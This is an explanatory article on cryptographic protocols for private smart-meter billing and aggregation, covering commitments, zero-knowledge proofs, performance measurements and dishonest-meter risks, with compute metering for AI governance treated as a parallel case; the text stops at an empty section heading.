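# Privacy-preserving smart meter billing and aggregation protocols as precedent for compute metering

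## Electricity meters, compute meters and the cryptography of private readings

A smart meter records how much electricity a household uses in each short interval and sends those figures to the energy industry over a communications network. An older meter shows only a running total that someone has to read in person. The finer data help the industry charge different prices at different hours and plan its power lines, but they also reveal in fair detail what people do at home. From 2010 on, cryptographers designed protocols that would let the industry calculate bills and total usage without seeing each household's detailed readings. The protocols could run on real meters, but few companies or governments adopted them.

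Some researchers in AI governance want to measure how much computation AI chips perform so that an outside party can trust the result, while the company running the chips keeps its work confidential. The protocols for private electricity metering are an earlier attempt to do much the same thing.

### What the meter records and who wants it

A reading is the amount a meter records for one interval, such as 0.3 kilowatt-hours between 18:00 and 18:15. *Smart Meter Data Privacy*, by Asghar, Dán and colleagues, reports that meters in most countries record and can transmit readings about every 15 minutes, though hourly and daily reporting also occur. The readings travel by power line, short-range radio or mobile network, often through a substation, to the head-end, the central computer system that collects them from many meters. At 15-minute intervals, a household produces 35,040 readings a year.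 Its series of readings is called its load profile.

Several parties have a use for this. The supplier, which sells the electricity and bills for it, needs to know when a customer used power if the price per unit depends on the time (a time-of-use tariff). The network operator, which runs the local wires, needs to know the load on them. Suppliers also need usage data for settlement, in which they pay for any gap between the electricity they contracted in advance and what their customers used. *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies for electricity grids by Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Danezis, adds forecasting and fraud detection. For example, a company can detect theft by comparing the power that flows into a street with the sum of the street's meter readings.

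Asghar and colleagues point out that monthly billing can use delayed data, but both the amounts and the times must be correct. Running the network requires data in near real time, but a total for a whole feeder (the line that supplies a group of homes) is often enough. Locating a fault, however, may require individual readings. For most other uses of meter data, the industry needs a number computed from the readings and could in principle do without the readings themselves.

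### What a load profile reveals

*Non-Intrusive Occupancy Monitoring using Smart Meters* (Chen, Barker and colleagues, 2013) tested how well meter data reveal whether anybody is home. The method relies on people switching things on when they are in. The researchers fitted two homes with sensors and used the occupants' phones to establish when anybody was actually there. In one home they counted 7,765 physical interactions with lights and appliances over 71 days, about ten an hour whenever the home was occupied. Their detector used only the meter data. It took the average, variability and range of power use, treated the highest night-time value of each as a stand-in for an empty house, and reported somebody at home whenever a daytime value exceeded it. This crude rule separated occupied from empty periods better than a more elaborate method that first tried to identify each appliance, although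 two homes are a small sample. The signal also weakens as the data get coarser. In the paper's illustration, an occupied home might draw twice the average power of an empty one in five-minute data, but only 1.1 times as much in hourly data.

In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that recording less often would solve the problem. They used a year of 15-minute data from 1,208 Austrian households to train classifiers to guess eight facts about a household from one arbitrarily chosen week of readings. They scored the guesses on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Guesses about whether more than two people lived in the home scored 0.57 with 15-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. Scores fell as the interval between readings grew from one hour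 to one day, then levelled off again. For dwelling size and heat-pump heating, they fell from about 0.65 with the finest readings to about 0.36 when the classifier had only one number for the entire week.

European Union rules require a resolution of at least 15 minutes, and moving to hourly readings would give a household very little extra privacy of this kind. Even a total alone leaks some information, and cryptography applied to the readings cannot prevent that if the total must be disclosed.

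Removing names from the readings does not protect privacy much either. Jawurek and colleagues describe an experiment on 53 households over 221 days in which a classifier could distinguish the households by their consumption alone. They also recall that in the 1970s, long before smart meters, German police used records of low electricity consumption and cash payment to find the safe house of a member of the Red Army Faction, a practice ruled illegal at the time.

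Some of the more alarming claims in this literature have less evidence behind them. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) tabulates the secrets that researchers consider detectable in load profiles, citing nearly thirty works for appliance use but only two each for beliefs and for illness or disability, and one for employment status. Appliance detection is well supported and remains an active field. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) use minute-level data and defend against six attack models by having a home battery imitate the electrical signatures of appliances. Their defence cut the attackers' detection scores by about 80%. Because a battery changes the power drawn from the grid, it also protects against someone who taps the power line, whereas the cryptographic protocols protect only what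 the meter reports.

### What compute metering is

Compute metering means measuring how much computation AI chips perform, in a way that an outside party can trust. The usual unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Regulators are interested because training computation is a measurable, if rough, guide to what a model can do. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that this threshold relies on figures the developers report themselves, as did the reporting rule that the US government revoked in January 2025. Neither rule included an independent technical check. Parties to a treaty would have even less reason to take each other's word. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled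 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that a party that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules has a motive to race ahead. They propose that chips count their own activity and sign the counts. Ansari rates metering on the chip as plausible but still in need of research and development.

O'Gara and colleagues give several reasons why operators, the companies or agencies that run the chips, might keep usage data private: trade secrets, the sensitivity of government and military work, and the danger that a leak would tell competitors about a breakthrough. They add that even the fear of leaks could push developers to move faster. A detailed usage log shows the kind of work as well as the amount, because a large training run has a recognisable pattern of steady throughput near the peak and regular traffic between chips. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training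 with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw, network bandwidth and processor use. This resembles identifying an appliance from a household's load profile. However, the result came from cooperative cloud environments, and distinguishing training from other work falls far short of reconstructing a trade secret. The case for keeping compute data confidential therefore rests more on operators' fears than on demonstrated attacks, whereas attacks on household meter data have been demonstrated.

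### The problem they share

In both electricity metering and compute metering, one party must trust a number computed from data that another party will not show. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, Rial and Danezis use "integrity" for the demand that the supplier can be sure the bill follows from the real readings and tariff, and "privacy" for the demand that the supplier learns nothing except the bill.

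A household could keep its readings private by simply announcing what it owed, or let the supplier check the sum by handing over every reading. Doing both requires the meter to certify the readings at the source. The meter sits in the home of the person who would gain from a low figure, so it has to be tamper-evident, meaning that physical interference leaves signs an inspector can detect. Once the readings are certified, a device that the supplier does not trust can calculate the bill, provided that it also produces evidence the supplier can check. A compute meter would be in the same position, inside a data centre that belongs to the party under scrutiny.

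### The cryptographic tools

A *signature* is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check. If a meter signs "interval 48, 0.3 kWh" and the household changes 0.3 to 0.2, the check fails.

A signature alone protects the supplier and exposes the household, because the supplier has to see the message to check it. So the meter can sign a commitment instead. A *commitment* is a number that fixes a hidden value: nobody can change the value later, and nobody can read it from the commitment. Its *opening* is the hidden value together with a random number needed for checking it. The standard form, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, is

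$$C = g^r h^o$$

where $r$ is the reading, $o$ is the random number, and $g$ and $h$ are public. All arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by it. A toy version with the prime 23, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$ shows the mechanics. For a reading of 3 and a random number of 5, the commitment is $2^3 \cdot 3^5 = 1944$, which leaves a remainder of 12. The meter signs and publishes 12. The opening is the pair (3, 5), and anybody who receives it can redo the sum.

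The toy version is also small enough to break. Since $2^0 \cdot 3^4 = 81$ also leaves a remainder of 12, a dishonest household could claim to have used nothing by opening the same commitment as a reading of 0 with a random number of 4. With a prime hundreds of digits long, no practical computer could find such a second opening, as long as nobody knows which power of $g$ equals $h$. The commitment hides the reading because these other openings exist. Every reading from 0 to 10 gives 12 with some random number, so a person who sees only the 12 learns nothing about the reading.

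Commitments or ciphertexts are *additively homomorphic* if one can combine them into a commitment to, or an encryption of, the sum of the hidden values. Pedersen commitments have this property because exponents add when powers multiply:

$$C_1 C_2 = g^{r_1} h^{o_1} \cdot g^{r_2} h^{o_2} = g^{r_1 + r_2}\, h^{o_1 + o_2}$$

A second reading of 4, with a random number of 2, has the commitment $2^4 \cdot 3^2 = 144$, which leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying the two commitments gives $12 \cdot 6 = 72$, which leaves 3. The household reveals only the sum of the readings and the sum of the random numbers, both 7, and the supplier confirms that $2^7 \cdot 3^7$ also leaves 3. The supplier knows that the two readings add up to 7 but cannot tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 1 and 6. By the same rule, raising a commitment to the power of a price multiplies the hidden reading by that price, which is most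 of what a time-of-use bill requires.

Some billing calculations need more than addition and multiplication by a known price. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else about them. For instance, a household could prove that a committed reading lies between 0 and 5 without showing that it is 3. Rial and Danezis need such proofs when the price per unit depends on how much the household used, since the price would then reveal the consumption.

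*Masking* is a lighter technique for groups. It adds a secret number to each reading so that the result looks random, and the secret numbers cancel in the total. Suppose three homes used 3, 4 and 5 units and hold the masks 20, −7 and −13. They send 23, −3 and −8, which add up to 12, the true total. Someone who does not know the masks cannot work out a home's reading from its message alone.

*Differential privacy* guarantees that a published figure would be almost as likely if one party's data had been different. Designers achieve this by adding random noise to the result. If the true total is 12, the operator might publish 14. A reader who knows that the other two homes used a total of 9 can no longer subtract to find that the third used 3.

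The last tool addresses a different risk from the others. Asghar and colleagues distinguish cryptographic privacy, where a computation leaks nothing beyond its result, from statistical privacy, which limits what people can infer from the result. In their example, an attacker obtains a year of anonymised hourly profiles and, separately, a list of blackouts by place and time. The attacker then works out where the households are by matching dips in the profiles to the blackouts. Perfect encryption during both computations would not have prevented this.

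### Three tasks

Cryptographers proposed designs for three tasks. The first is to bill one household privately. The bill is the sum of the home's readings over time, weighted by price. It must carry the customer's name, so anonymity is not a solution. It must also be exact, but it can arrive weeks later.

The second task is to compute a private total over many households for a single interval. The network operator wants this total quickly for an aggregation group, the set of meters whose readings are added together, so failures matter more. If one of the three homes in the masking example loses its connection, the remaining masks no longer cancel and the total is meaningless.

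The third is a private published statistic, such as a load report that a network operator releases to outsiders. Exact totals can reveal an individual reading even when nobody has seen it. If two published sums cover the same street, one with a particular house and one without it, the difference is that house's consumption. Adding noise prevents this but makes the totals less accurate, which is usually acceptable for planning but not for billing.

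## Proving a bill correct without showing the readings

Rial and Danezis published their private billing protocol as a Microsoft research report in 2010 and as a conference paper in 2011. The household keeps its readings and the supplier receives the amount due, with evidence that it follows from the real readings and the tariff in force. Earlier studies of meter privacy had assumed that a supplier could not charge time-of-use prices without seeing when each customer used power.

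### Who does what

The protocol has three parties. The *meter* measures consumption and certifies the readings. The *user* is the household or, in practice, a device or service that acts for it, such as a phone, a web browser or an online service the household trusts. The *supplier* sets prices and collects payment.

Only the meter has to be tamper-evident, and it does very little because the user's device calculates the bill. Rial and Danezis wanted a simple meter so that it would be cheap, easy to certify, and would not have to change when the tariff does. Other designs calculate the bill inside the meter or, as in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2010), in a plug-in device between the meter and the supplier.

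Before billing starts, each party creates a signing key, and the supplier also generates the public numbers $g$ and $h$ for the commitments. The supplier therefore knows how $g$ and $h$ are related, which would let it open a commitment to a false value. This does little harm, because the commitments are meant to stop the user from changing a reading, and the user does not know the relation. Knowing the relation doesn't help the supplier read a hidden value either. The supplier must prove to the user that it chose $g$ and $h$ properly, because badly chosen numbers could make the readings easier to uncover.

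The supplier then writes its tariff as a table and signs every row. A row might give a price of 30 per unit between 18:00 and 18:30. The signature prevents the user from inventing a row with a lower price. When prices change, the supplier can sign the new table with a new key, so rows from the old table fail verification.

For each interval, the meter makes one commitment to the reading and another to the time. It signs both commitments and a counter that goes up by one each time, then gives the user the signed package and the openings. The user's device checks each package on arrival and reports a faulty meter if the signature or an opening fails.

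At the end of the billing period, the user's device looks up the price for each reading, adds up the bill and prepares the evidence. It sends the supplier the evidence and a signed message with the total, the opening of the total and the meter's signed commitments, but no opening for any single reading. The supplier checks the signatures and the evidence, then combines the commitments and checks that the result opens to the stated total. Because the user signed the message, the supplier cannot later claim that the user reported a different bill.

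The supplier can also ask to see a particular reading, for example to investigate suspected theft. If the user agrees, the device opens only that reading's commitment, and the supplier can verify that the figure is the one the meter signed.

The counter stops a household from dropping the packages from its most expensive evenings and sending valid evidence about the rest. The supplier keeps its own count and accepts only packages numbered consecutively from the end of the previous bill. If that bill ended at number 4,000, the packages for a 30-day month of half-hourly readings must be numbered 4,001 to 5,440. If the household leaves out number 4,731, no other package can fill the gap, because the meter's signature covers the number as well as the commitments. Submitting a cheap reading twice fails for the same reason.

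The supplier can tell if the last few packages are missing, even though dropping them leaves no gap in the numbering, because it knows that the meter produces 48 readings a day. A road-toll meter produces more readings when the car travels more, so Rial and Danezis suggested that such a meter should sign a final count for each period. *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited* (Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2016) built this count into the protocol.

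They also allowed for several meters per user. In their example, an apartment has one water meter indoors and another on its washing machine in a shared laundry room. Separate bills would reveal how much the household spends on laundry, but a joint proof reveals only the total price. The supplier signs a list of the meters that belong on the bill, so the user cannot leave one out.

### The fast version, for prices the supplier already knows

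Under an ordinary time-of-use tariff, the unit price depends only on when the electricity is used. The supplier knows which interval each commitment covers and the price for that interval, so it can apply the prices to the commitments itself.

Let $r_i$ be the reading in interval $i$, $o_i$ the random number that hides it, and $p_i$ the price. The meter has signed $C_i = g^{r_i} h^{o_i}$. The user sends two sums:

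$$B = \sum_i r_i\,p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad O = \sum_i o_i\,p_i$$

$B$ is the bill and $O$ is the combined random number. The supplier raises each commitment to the power of its price, multiplies the results together, and checks that

$$\prod_i C_i^{\,p_i} = g^{B} h^{O}$$

The two sides agree for an honest user because $C_i^{\,p_i} = g^{r_i p_i} h^{o_i p_i}$, and multiplying these terms adds up their exponents. Here is a bill with three readings:

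| Interval | Reading | Price | Random number | Reading × price | Random number × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 150 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | | | | 180 | 280 |

The household reports a bill of 180 and a combined random number of 280. The supplier calculates $C_1^{10}\, C_2^{30}\, C_3^{10}$ and compares it with $g^{180} h^{280}$. In the toy arithmetic of the previous section, with the prime 23, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, the three commitments are 8, 16 and 13, and both sides leave a remainder of 1. If the household claimed a bill of 170 with the same combined random number, $g^{170} h^{280}$ would leave a remainder of 2 and the check would fail. With numbers of realistic size, the household could not find another combined random number that made the false bill pass.

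This version needs no zero-knowledge proof because the supplier multiplies by the prices itself, using commitments that the meter signed, so the user performs no hidden step that the supplier has to trust. The combined random number reveals nothing beyond the bill. Readings of 5, 4 and 1 would also have cost 180, and with other random numbers they would fit the same three commitments and the same combined number, so the supplier cannot tell them from the actual readings.

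The method also allows a fixed charge per interval. Both sides must use the same price list, so the supplier gives each tariff an identifier and the user includes it in the payment message.

### Tariffs that depend on hidden consumption

The fast version fails if the price per unit depends on how much the household used in an interval, because the price would then reveal information about the reading. For such tariffs, Rial and Danezis designed a general version in which the user proves that they applied the right row of the tariff without showing which one.

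In their example, the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each, and everything above 7 units costs 8 each. A household that used 9 units owes $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 5 + 2 \times 8 = 42$. The supplier signs these rows:

| Units from | Units to | Price per unit | Cost of all units below this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | maximum | 8 | 26 |

The last column lets the user calculate the price with a single lookup. For a reading of 9, the user takes the bottom row and works out $(9 - 7) \times 8 + 26 = 42$. The user then commits to the price of 42 and proves in zero knowledge that the supplier signed the row, that the hidden reading lies within the row's limits, and that the formula gives the hidden price. The supplier sees neither the 9 nor the 42. It multiplies together the price commitments for all the intervals and checks only that the product opens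 to the total bill.

Proving that the supplier signed the row requires a kind of signature devised by the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya. The user can scramble the signature so that the supplier cannot match it with the one it issued, and can still prove that the signature is valid for a set of hidden numbers. The supplier learns that the user holds a row of the real tariff, but not which row.

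To use the bottom row, the user must prove that $m$, the reading minus 7, is not negative. The range proof relies on the fact that $4m + 1$ is the sum of three squares for any whole number $m$ that is zero or positive. A reading of 9 gives $m = 2$, and $4 \times 2 + 1 = 9 = 1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2$. The user commits to 1, 2 and 2 and proves that the equation holds. A reading of 6 gives $m = -1$, and the user cannot complete the proof because no three squares add up to $-3$. The user proves the upper limit in the same way.

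Many tariffs with rising rates do not need the general version. If the rate depends only on the month's total consumption, the bill reveals that total anyway, so the household could use the fast version with every price set to 1, disclose the total, and let the supplier work out the charge. The general version is useful when the rate depends on consumption in short intervals, or when a tariff combines several rules. Rial and Danezis mention a tariff that prices each day's total on a curve and takes 10% off the final bill if consumption passes a threshold.

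The 2016 paper mainly addresses curved tariffs, which a supplier can describe as a series of polynomials, each covering one range of consumption. In the original protocol, the supplier signs every coefficient, so the proof grows with the degree of the polynomial. Rial and colleagues replaced the coefficients with a *polynomial commitment*, a single short value that fixes the whole polynomial. The supplier signs this value together with the range it covers. The user evaluates the polynomial at the hidden reading and proves that the hidden price is the correct result. The size of this proof does not depend on the degree. The paper gives no new timings, and household electricity tariffs are probably too simple to need the improvement. The paper also describes how to handle a tariff that depends on the previous month's consumption. The user commits to last month's total and proves, without revealing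 it, that it is the sum of the signed readings and falls into a particular price band.

A price can also depend on other customers' consumption. *Transparent Electricity Pricing with Privacy* (Reijsbergen, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a tariff that charges a peak rate when total demand among a retailer's customers exceeds a threshold, or when the customer's own demand does. A household cannot check the total, and the retailer would profit from overstating it. The retailer sees all the readings and uses commitments and range proofs to show customers that the peak rate applies without revealing their neighbours' consumption. The paper justifies this access by saying that the retailer needs the readings anyway to calculate the bills, but Rial and Danezis had refuted that assumption ten years earlier. However, a supplier that could not see the readings would need a separate protocol to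 add up its customers' demand.

### Speed and size

Rial and Danezis programmed both versions and timed them on one core of a 2.83 GHz server processor. With 2,048-bit numbers, the stronger of the two settings they tested, they measured:

| | Fast version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Readings proved per second | about 243,000 | about 24 |
| Readings verified per second | about 28,400 | about 11 |
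| Data sent per 1,000 readings | about 250 KB | about 10.6 MB |

A thousand half-hourly readings cover about three weeks. In the general version, the user would take around 40 seconds to prove a bill for that period, and the supplier would take a minute and a half to verify it. In the fast version, the user would take about 4 milliseconds and the supplier about 35. The user's part is quicker there because the user only multiplies and adds ordinary numbers, while the supplier has to raise large numbers to powers. Nearly all of the 250 KB consists of the thousand commitments, at 256 bytes each. Rial and Danezis estimated that switching to elliptic curves would cut this to about 20 KB.

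They also calculated that one core running the fast version could verify three weeks of readings from 27 million British homes in about 12 days, so a single core would more than keep up. At the measured speed of the general version, the same job would take one core about 76 years, and keeping up would require some 1,300 cores running all the time. A national industry could afford that too, but the expense would be unnecessary for a tariff that the fast version can handle.

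The browser test used the fast version, written as a component for Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in. It ran in Internet Explorer 8 on a 2.66 GHz computer that also acted as the supplier's server. Proving a week's bill of 336 readings took 190 milliseconds, and verifying it took 107. Per reading, proving was over a hundred times slower than in the server program and verifying was about nine times slower, but a customer would hardly notice the delay. The test did not include a real network or a real meter.

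Papers on meter privacy still cite the overhead of cryptography as a reason to use other methods. *A Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering Billing Protocol with Dynamic Tariff Policy Adjustment* (2025) argues that commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and similar techniques often add significant computing, memory and communication overhead, and alters the readings instead. This objection applies somewhat to the general version but very little to the fast one, at least on the user's and the supplier's side.

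The meter is a harder case because its processor is much weaker. Rial and Danezis did not measure its workload, but argued from published work on smart cards that a cheap chip could manage one commitment every 15 or 30 minutes and one signature per billing period. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) supports their argument. The meter can calculate most of a commitment before it takes the reading, since the random part $h^{o_i}$ does not depend on the reading. That leaves about 32 multiplications of large numbers, which the slides describe as feasible even for existing meters with 8-bit processors. The later trial on one hundred real meters did not include the billing protocol, so it did not test whether they could handle this work.

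The protocol adds little to the meter's traffic if the meter sends its data in large batches. In Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering*, a guide for meter manufacturers, the meter and the customer share a secret key. The meter derives the random numbers from this key and encrypts the readings with it. The customer's device can then rebuild every commitment, so the meter doesn't need to send them. For each reading, the meter sends 4 bytes for the time and 4 for the encrypted value, as it would without the protocol. It also sends one 256-byte signature per batch, which adds 67% to a daily batch but only 2% to a monthly one. Rial and Danezis put the extra traffic at zero because they compared their meter with one that already signs its batches.

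### If the meter works for the supplier

The security proof in the 2011 paper assumes that only one party cheats. Rial and Danezis considered the possible alliances and found that only one between the supplier and the meter matters. The supplier often provides the meter and could arrange with the manufacturer to have it altered before installation. The user and the supplier have no reason to conspire against the meter, and the user cannot corrupt the meter if the tamper-evident casing works.

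The simplest attack is for the supplier to set the starting value of the meter's random number generator, which lets it reproduce every $o_i$. It can then divide the commitment $C_i$ by $h^{o_i}$ to get $g^{r_i}$, and try possible readings until one matches. In the toy example, a supplier that knows the first random number is 7 can take the commitment 8, try readings of 0, 1 and 2, and find that 2 matches. A real half-hour reading has more possible values, but a computer can try them all almost at once. The user would see nothing wrong, because all the signatures and openings would be valid.

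A dishonest meter could also leak readings through its signatures, which the supplier receives as part of the bill. Rial and colleagues point out that a meter could manipulate a signature's value to carry a message.

Rial and Danezis proposed a fix that keeps the meter's output from reaching the supplier. The meter signs the plain reading, time and counter and gives them to the user. The user's device makes the commitments with its own random numbers, then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid meter signature on the committed values, without revealing the signature. Bad random numbers inside the meter no longer matter, and the supplier never sees a signature in which the meter could have hidden information. The 2016 protocol uses this design throughout.

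Protecting a household against its own meter requires a zero-knowledge proof for every reading, even under a plain time-of-use tariff, so the household cannot have both this protection and the speed of the fast version. The figure for 27 million homes applies only where households trust their meters.

Even with this repair, a meter can send a signal through the number of readings it produces, so Rial and colleagues recommend fixing that number in advance. If the meter has another way to reach the supplier, such as a hidden radio, no billing protocol can stop it from leaking the readings, because it necessarily has access to them.

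Smart meters are built to communicate, which makes this last condition awkward. The 2011 paper requires that the measuring core send nothing to the supplier except through the user. In Microsoft's guide, the meter sends its encrypted readings and signatures to storage that the supplier may run, and the customer's device fetches them from there. A meter that follows the protocol reveals nothing this way, but one that doesn't could put anything into those messages. The guide also keeps the decryption key inside the meter, as a fallback in case customers do not calculate their bills regularly. Suppliers would probably insist on such a fallback. But a supplier that can obtain the key can decrypt every reading, so the household's privacy would depend partly on rules about when the supplier may use it. Someone would also have to inspect the meters for leaks, and Rial and Danezis observe that the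 authorities that certify meters have no established competence in privacy.

### What the bills themselves reveal

Even with honest meters, the supplier learns the bill, which contains information about the readings. *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* (Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial, 2011) describes the extreme case, in which the supplier knows from another source that a customer used the service in only one interval. The supplier can then divide the bill by the price in that interval to get the exact reading. In the paper's running example, which is about computing rather than electricity, an intelligence agency leases 10,000 processors on its own premises, pays by the hour, and worries that its adversaries will learn from the monthly bill how much it computed on particular days.

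A normal electricity bill is far less revealing. It gives the supplier one linear equation with 1,440 unknown readings for a 30-day month, and next month's bill concerns different readings. The danger comes from applying several tariffs to the same readings, since each one yields another equation. Suppose the supplier in the example above, which knows that readings of 2, 5 and 1 cost 180 in total, also obtains the bill under two other tariffs:

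$$\begin{aligned}
10r_1 + 30r_2 + 10r_3 &= 180\\
10r_1 + 10r_2 + 30r_3 &= 100\\
10r_1 + 10r_2 + 10r_3 &= 80
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives $20r_2 = 100$, so the second reading was 5. Subtracting it from the second gives $20r_3 = 20$, so the third reading was 1, and the first must have been 2. Each bill was correct, and each proof on its own revealed only the bill.

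A supplier might ask for more than one calculation for ordinary reasons, such as telling customers what they would have paid on a different plan or reissuing a bill after a pricing mistake. Rial and Danezis present it as an advantage that the same signed readings can be used for settlement, forecasting and energy advice. Recovering a month of half-hourly readings by simple algebra would take 1,440 independent equations, but a supplier could need fewer because readings are whole numbers within a limited range and it may already know some of them, for instance if the household was on holiday.

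A single carefully chosen tariff can make the bill reveal every reading. With prices of 1, 100 and 10,000, the same three readings would cost 10,502, and anyone could read 2, 5 and 1 from the pairs of digits, going right to left. A customer would surely object to those prices, but smaller oddities might go unnoticed and still make some readings easier to infer.

The user has some control, because the supplier cannot calculate a bill under a new tariff without the matching combined random number from the user's device. The exception is a tariff that the supplier can build by adding or subtracting tariffs for which it already has answers. The device could therefore refuse suspicious price lists or limit the number of calculations on any set of readings. The protocol includes no such limit, and a household that agreed to every request would gradually reveal its load profile. Danezis and colleagues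 propose adding random amounts to the bill, which protects the readings but makes the customer overpay, at least for a time.

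## Calculating the bill inside a trusted device

A household needs far less cryptography if everyone trusts one device to calculate the bill and send only the result. That device could leak the readings or report a false total. The designs differ mainly in which of these risks the household and the supplier have to accept.

### A plug-in component on the line to the supplier

Jawurek and colleagues, then at the software company SAP, moved the calculation into a separate box between the meter and the supplier. Once a day, the meter sends the box 96 quarter-hour readings, a commitment to each, the random numbers, and a signature over the commitments. The box fetches the price list and calculates the bill and the combined random number. It then removes the readings and the individual random numbers and sends the rest to the supplier. The supplier runs the same check as in the fast version of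 the Rial and Danezis protocol, which appeared at about the same time.

The supplier doesn't have to trust the box, because the check fails if the box reports too low a bill. The box needs no tamper-evident casing, and could be a home router, a Wi-Fi access point or a program on a PC. The household does have to trust the box with its readings, because a box that secretly sent them to somebody else would still produce valid bills. Both sides also have to trust the meter.

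The bill could be calculated in the small secure chip that already holds the meter's signing key, but Jawurek and colleagues object that such chips are expensive to develop and verify, so manufacturers keep their functions to a minimum. A chip that calculated bills would also have to receive tariffs and check that they were genuine, which would add an input channel and more code to verify. They make a similar objection to an earlier design in which the meter runs several programs side by side and proves to outsiders which software it is using. That meter needs a powerful processor and gives attackers more to attack.

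The box could work with message formats that meters already used. In SML, one such format, a meter answers a request with a table and can sign each column separately. The box deletes the columns with the readings and random numbers and adds the bill, and the signatures on the remaining columns stay valid. The supplier's system detects the missing columns and switches to checking the proof. If a home has no such box, the supplier receives the whole table and bills as usual. Customers could therefore adopt the system one at a time, as long as the meters could make commitments and the supplier had updated its software.

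Other setups are less convenient. If the meter encrypts its messages for the supplier, the box can't read them until somebody reconfigures the meter. A meter that reports over the mobile network bypasses the home's wiring, so it would have to send its data to the box, and the box would need its own connection.

Jawurek and colleagues tested a Java prototype on a 2.53 GHz laptop processor, with invented readings and no real meter. Making a day's 96 commitments took 126 milliseconds, and the supplier's check took about 9 milliseconds. The protocol sent 27,284 bytes a day, about 70 times the 384 bytes needed for the readings alone. More than half went only from the meter to the box. The supplier received 12,308 bytes, which even a slow mobile connection can carry.

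Daily billing weakens privacy in a way the paper does not discuss. The supplier receives about thirty bills a month, and under a flat tariff each one reveals that day's consumption. Two weeks of very low bills would suggest a holiday. Billing monthly would be an easy fix, since the same arithmetic works for a whole month.

### The same bill with and without commitments

Eccles and Halak (2017), in *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering*, programmed a version of each approach. In their simple protocol, the supplier sends the meter a signed price list, and the meter calculates the bill and returns a signed total. Their three-party protocol resembles the plug-in design: the meter commits to its readings, and a device belonging to the customer calculates the bill and sends the evidence. They measured both for a week of hourly readings, with a Raspberry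 Pi, a cheap single-board computer, standing in for the meter:

| | Meter calculates the bill | Customer's device calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the price list | 808 bytes | 808 bytes |
| Size of the weekly bill | 16 bytes | up to 211,923 bytes |
| Main cryptographic work in the meter | one signature, 2.2 milliseconds | 168 commitments, about 71 seconds each |

The 16 bytes can't include the signature, which takes 64 bytes in the scheme Eccles and Halak used, but the difference is still very large. The larger bill could also be made smaller, since they calculate a theoretical minimum of 89,232 bytes.

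At 71 seconds per commitment, the Raspberry Pi would spend about 3.3 hours a week computing them, or 2% of its time, so it could keep up even with quarter-hour readings. But a meter's processor is much weaker than a Raspberry Pi's, and the protocol would be useless if it slowed down in proportion.

*Designing Privacy-preserving Smart Meters with Low-cost Microcontrollers* (Molina-Markham, Danezis and colleagues, 2011) had already reported much better results from tests on weak processors. The prototype meter used a microcontroller that cost $3.30 and could produce a certified reading for a private billing protocol every 10 seconds. Less powerful chips, of the kind already inside deployed meters, needed 28 seconds, which is still a small fraction of a 15-minute interval.

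### Where the 71 seconds came from

Most of the difference comes from the size of the numbers. To make a commitment, the meter raises $h$ to the power of a random number, modulo a large prime. Doubling the length of the prime makes each multiplication roughly four times as much work, and doubling the length of the random number doubles the number of multiplications.

Jawurek and colleagues used a 1,024-bit prime and 160-bit random numbers. Eccles and Halak give a range of 2,048 to 4,094 bits for the prime, and their message sizes suggest a length near the top of that range. The theoretical minimum of 89,232 bytes equals 169 blocks of 528 bytes, one for each reading and one for the total. A number of about 4,096 bits would take up 512 of the 528 bytes in each block. Eccles and Halak's random numbers could be as long as the prime.

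Together, these choices mean that computing a commitment takes about 340 times as much work as in the plug-in prototype. The measured gap was larger, at about 870 times. Eccles and Halak needed 1.14 seconds per commitment on a desktop computer, whereas Jawurek and colleagues needed 1.3 milliseconds on their laptop processor. The remaining factor of two and a half must come from differences in software and machines. For instance, Jawurek and colleagues calculated powers of $g$ and $h$ in advance, which made their program 1.4 times faster.

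The long prime is reasonable, since 1,024 bits is now considered too short for security, but the long random numbers were avoidable. Eccles and Halak explain that they would normally pick 256-bit random numbers, but that the protocol produces larger ones because the customer's device multiplies them by prices and adds them up. The powers of $h$ repeat after $q$ steps, where $q$ is a 256-bit number, so the device can divide the combined random number by $q$ and keep the remainder without changing the result of the check. With 256-bit random numbers, the Raspberry Pi would have needed about 5 seconds.

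Elliptic curves would save much more, because they give comparable security with far shorter numbers. Jawurek and colleagues point out that commitments can use the same curves as the signatures in a meter's secure chip. Eccles and Halak timed elliptic-curve signatures at 2.2 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, and a commitment on a similar curve takes roughly two to three times the arithmetic of one signature. The 71 seconds therefore reflect one implementation and are poor evidence that commitments are too slow for meters.

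### How much the device has to do

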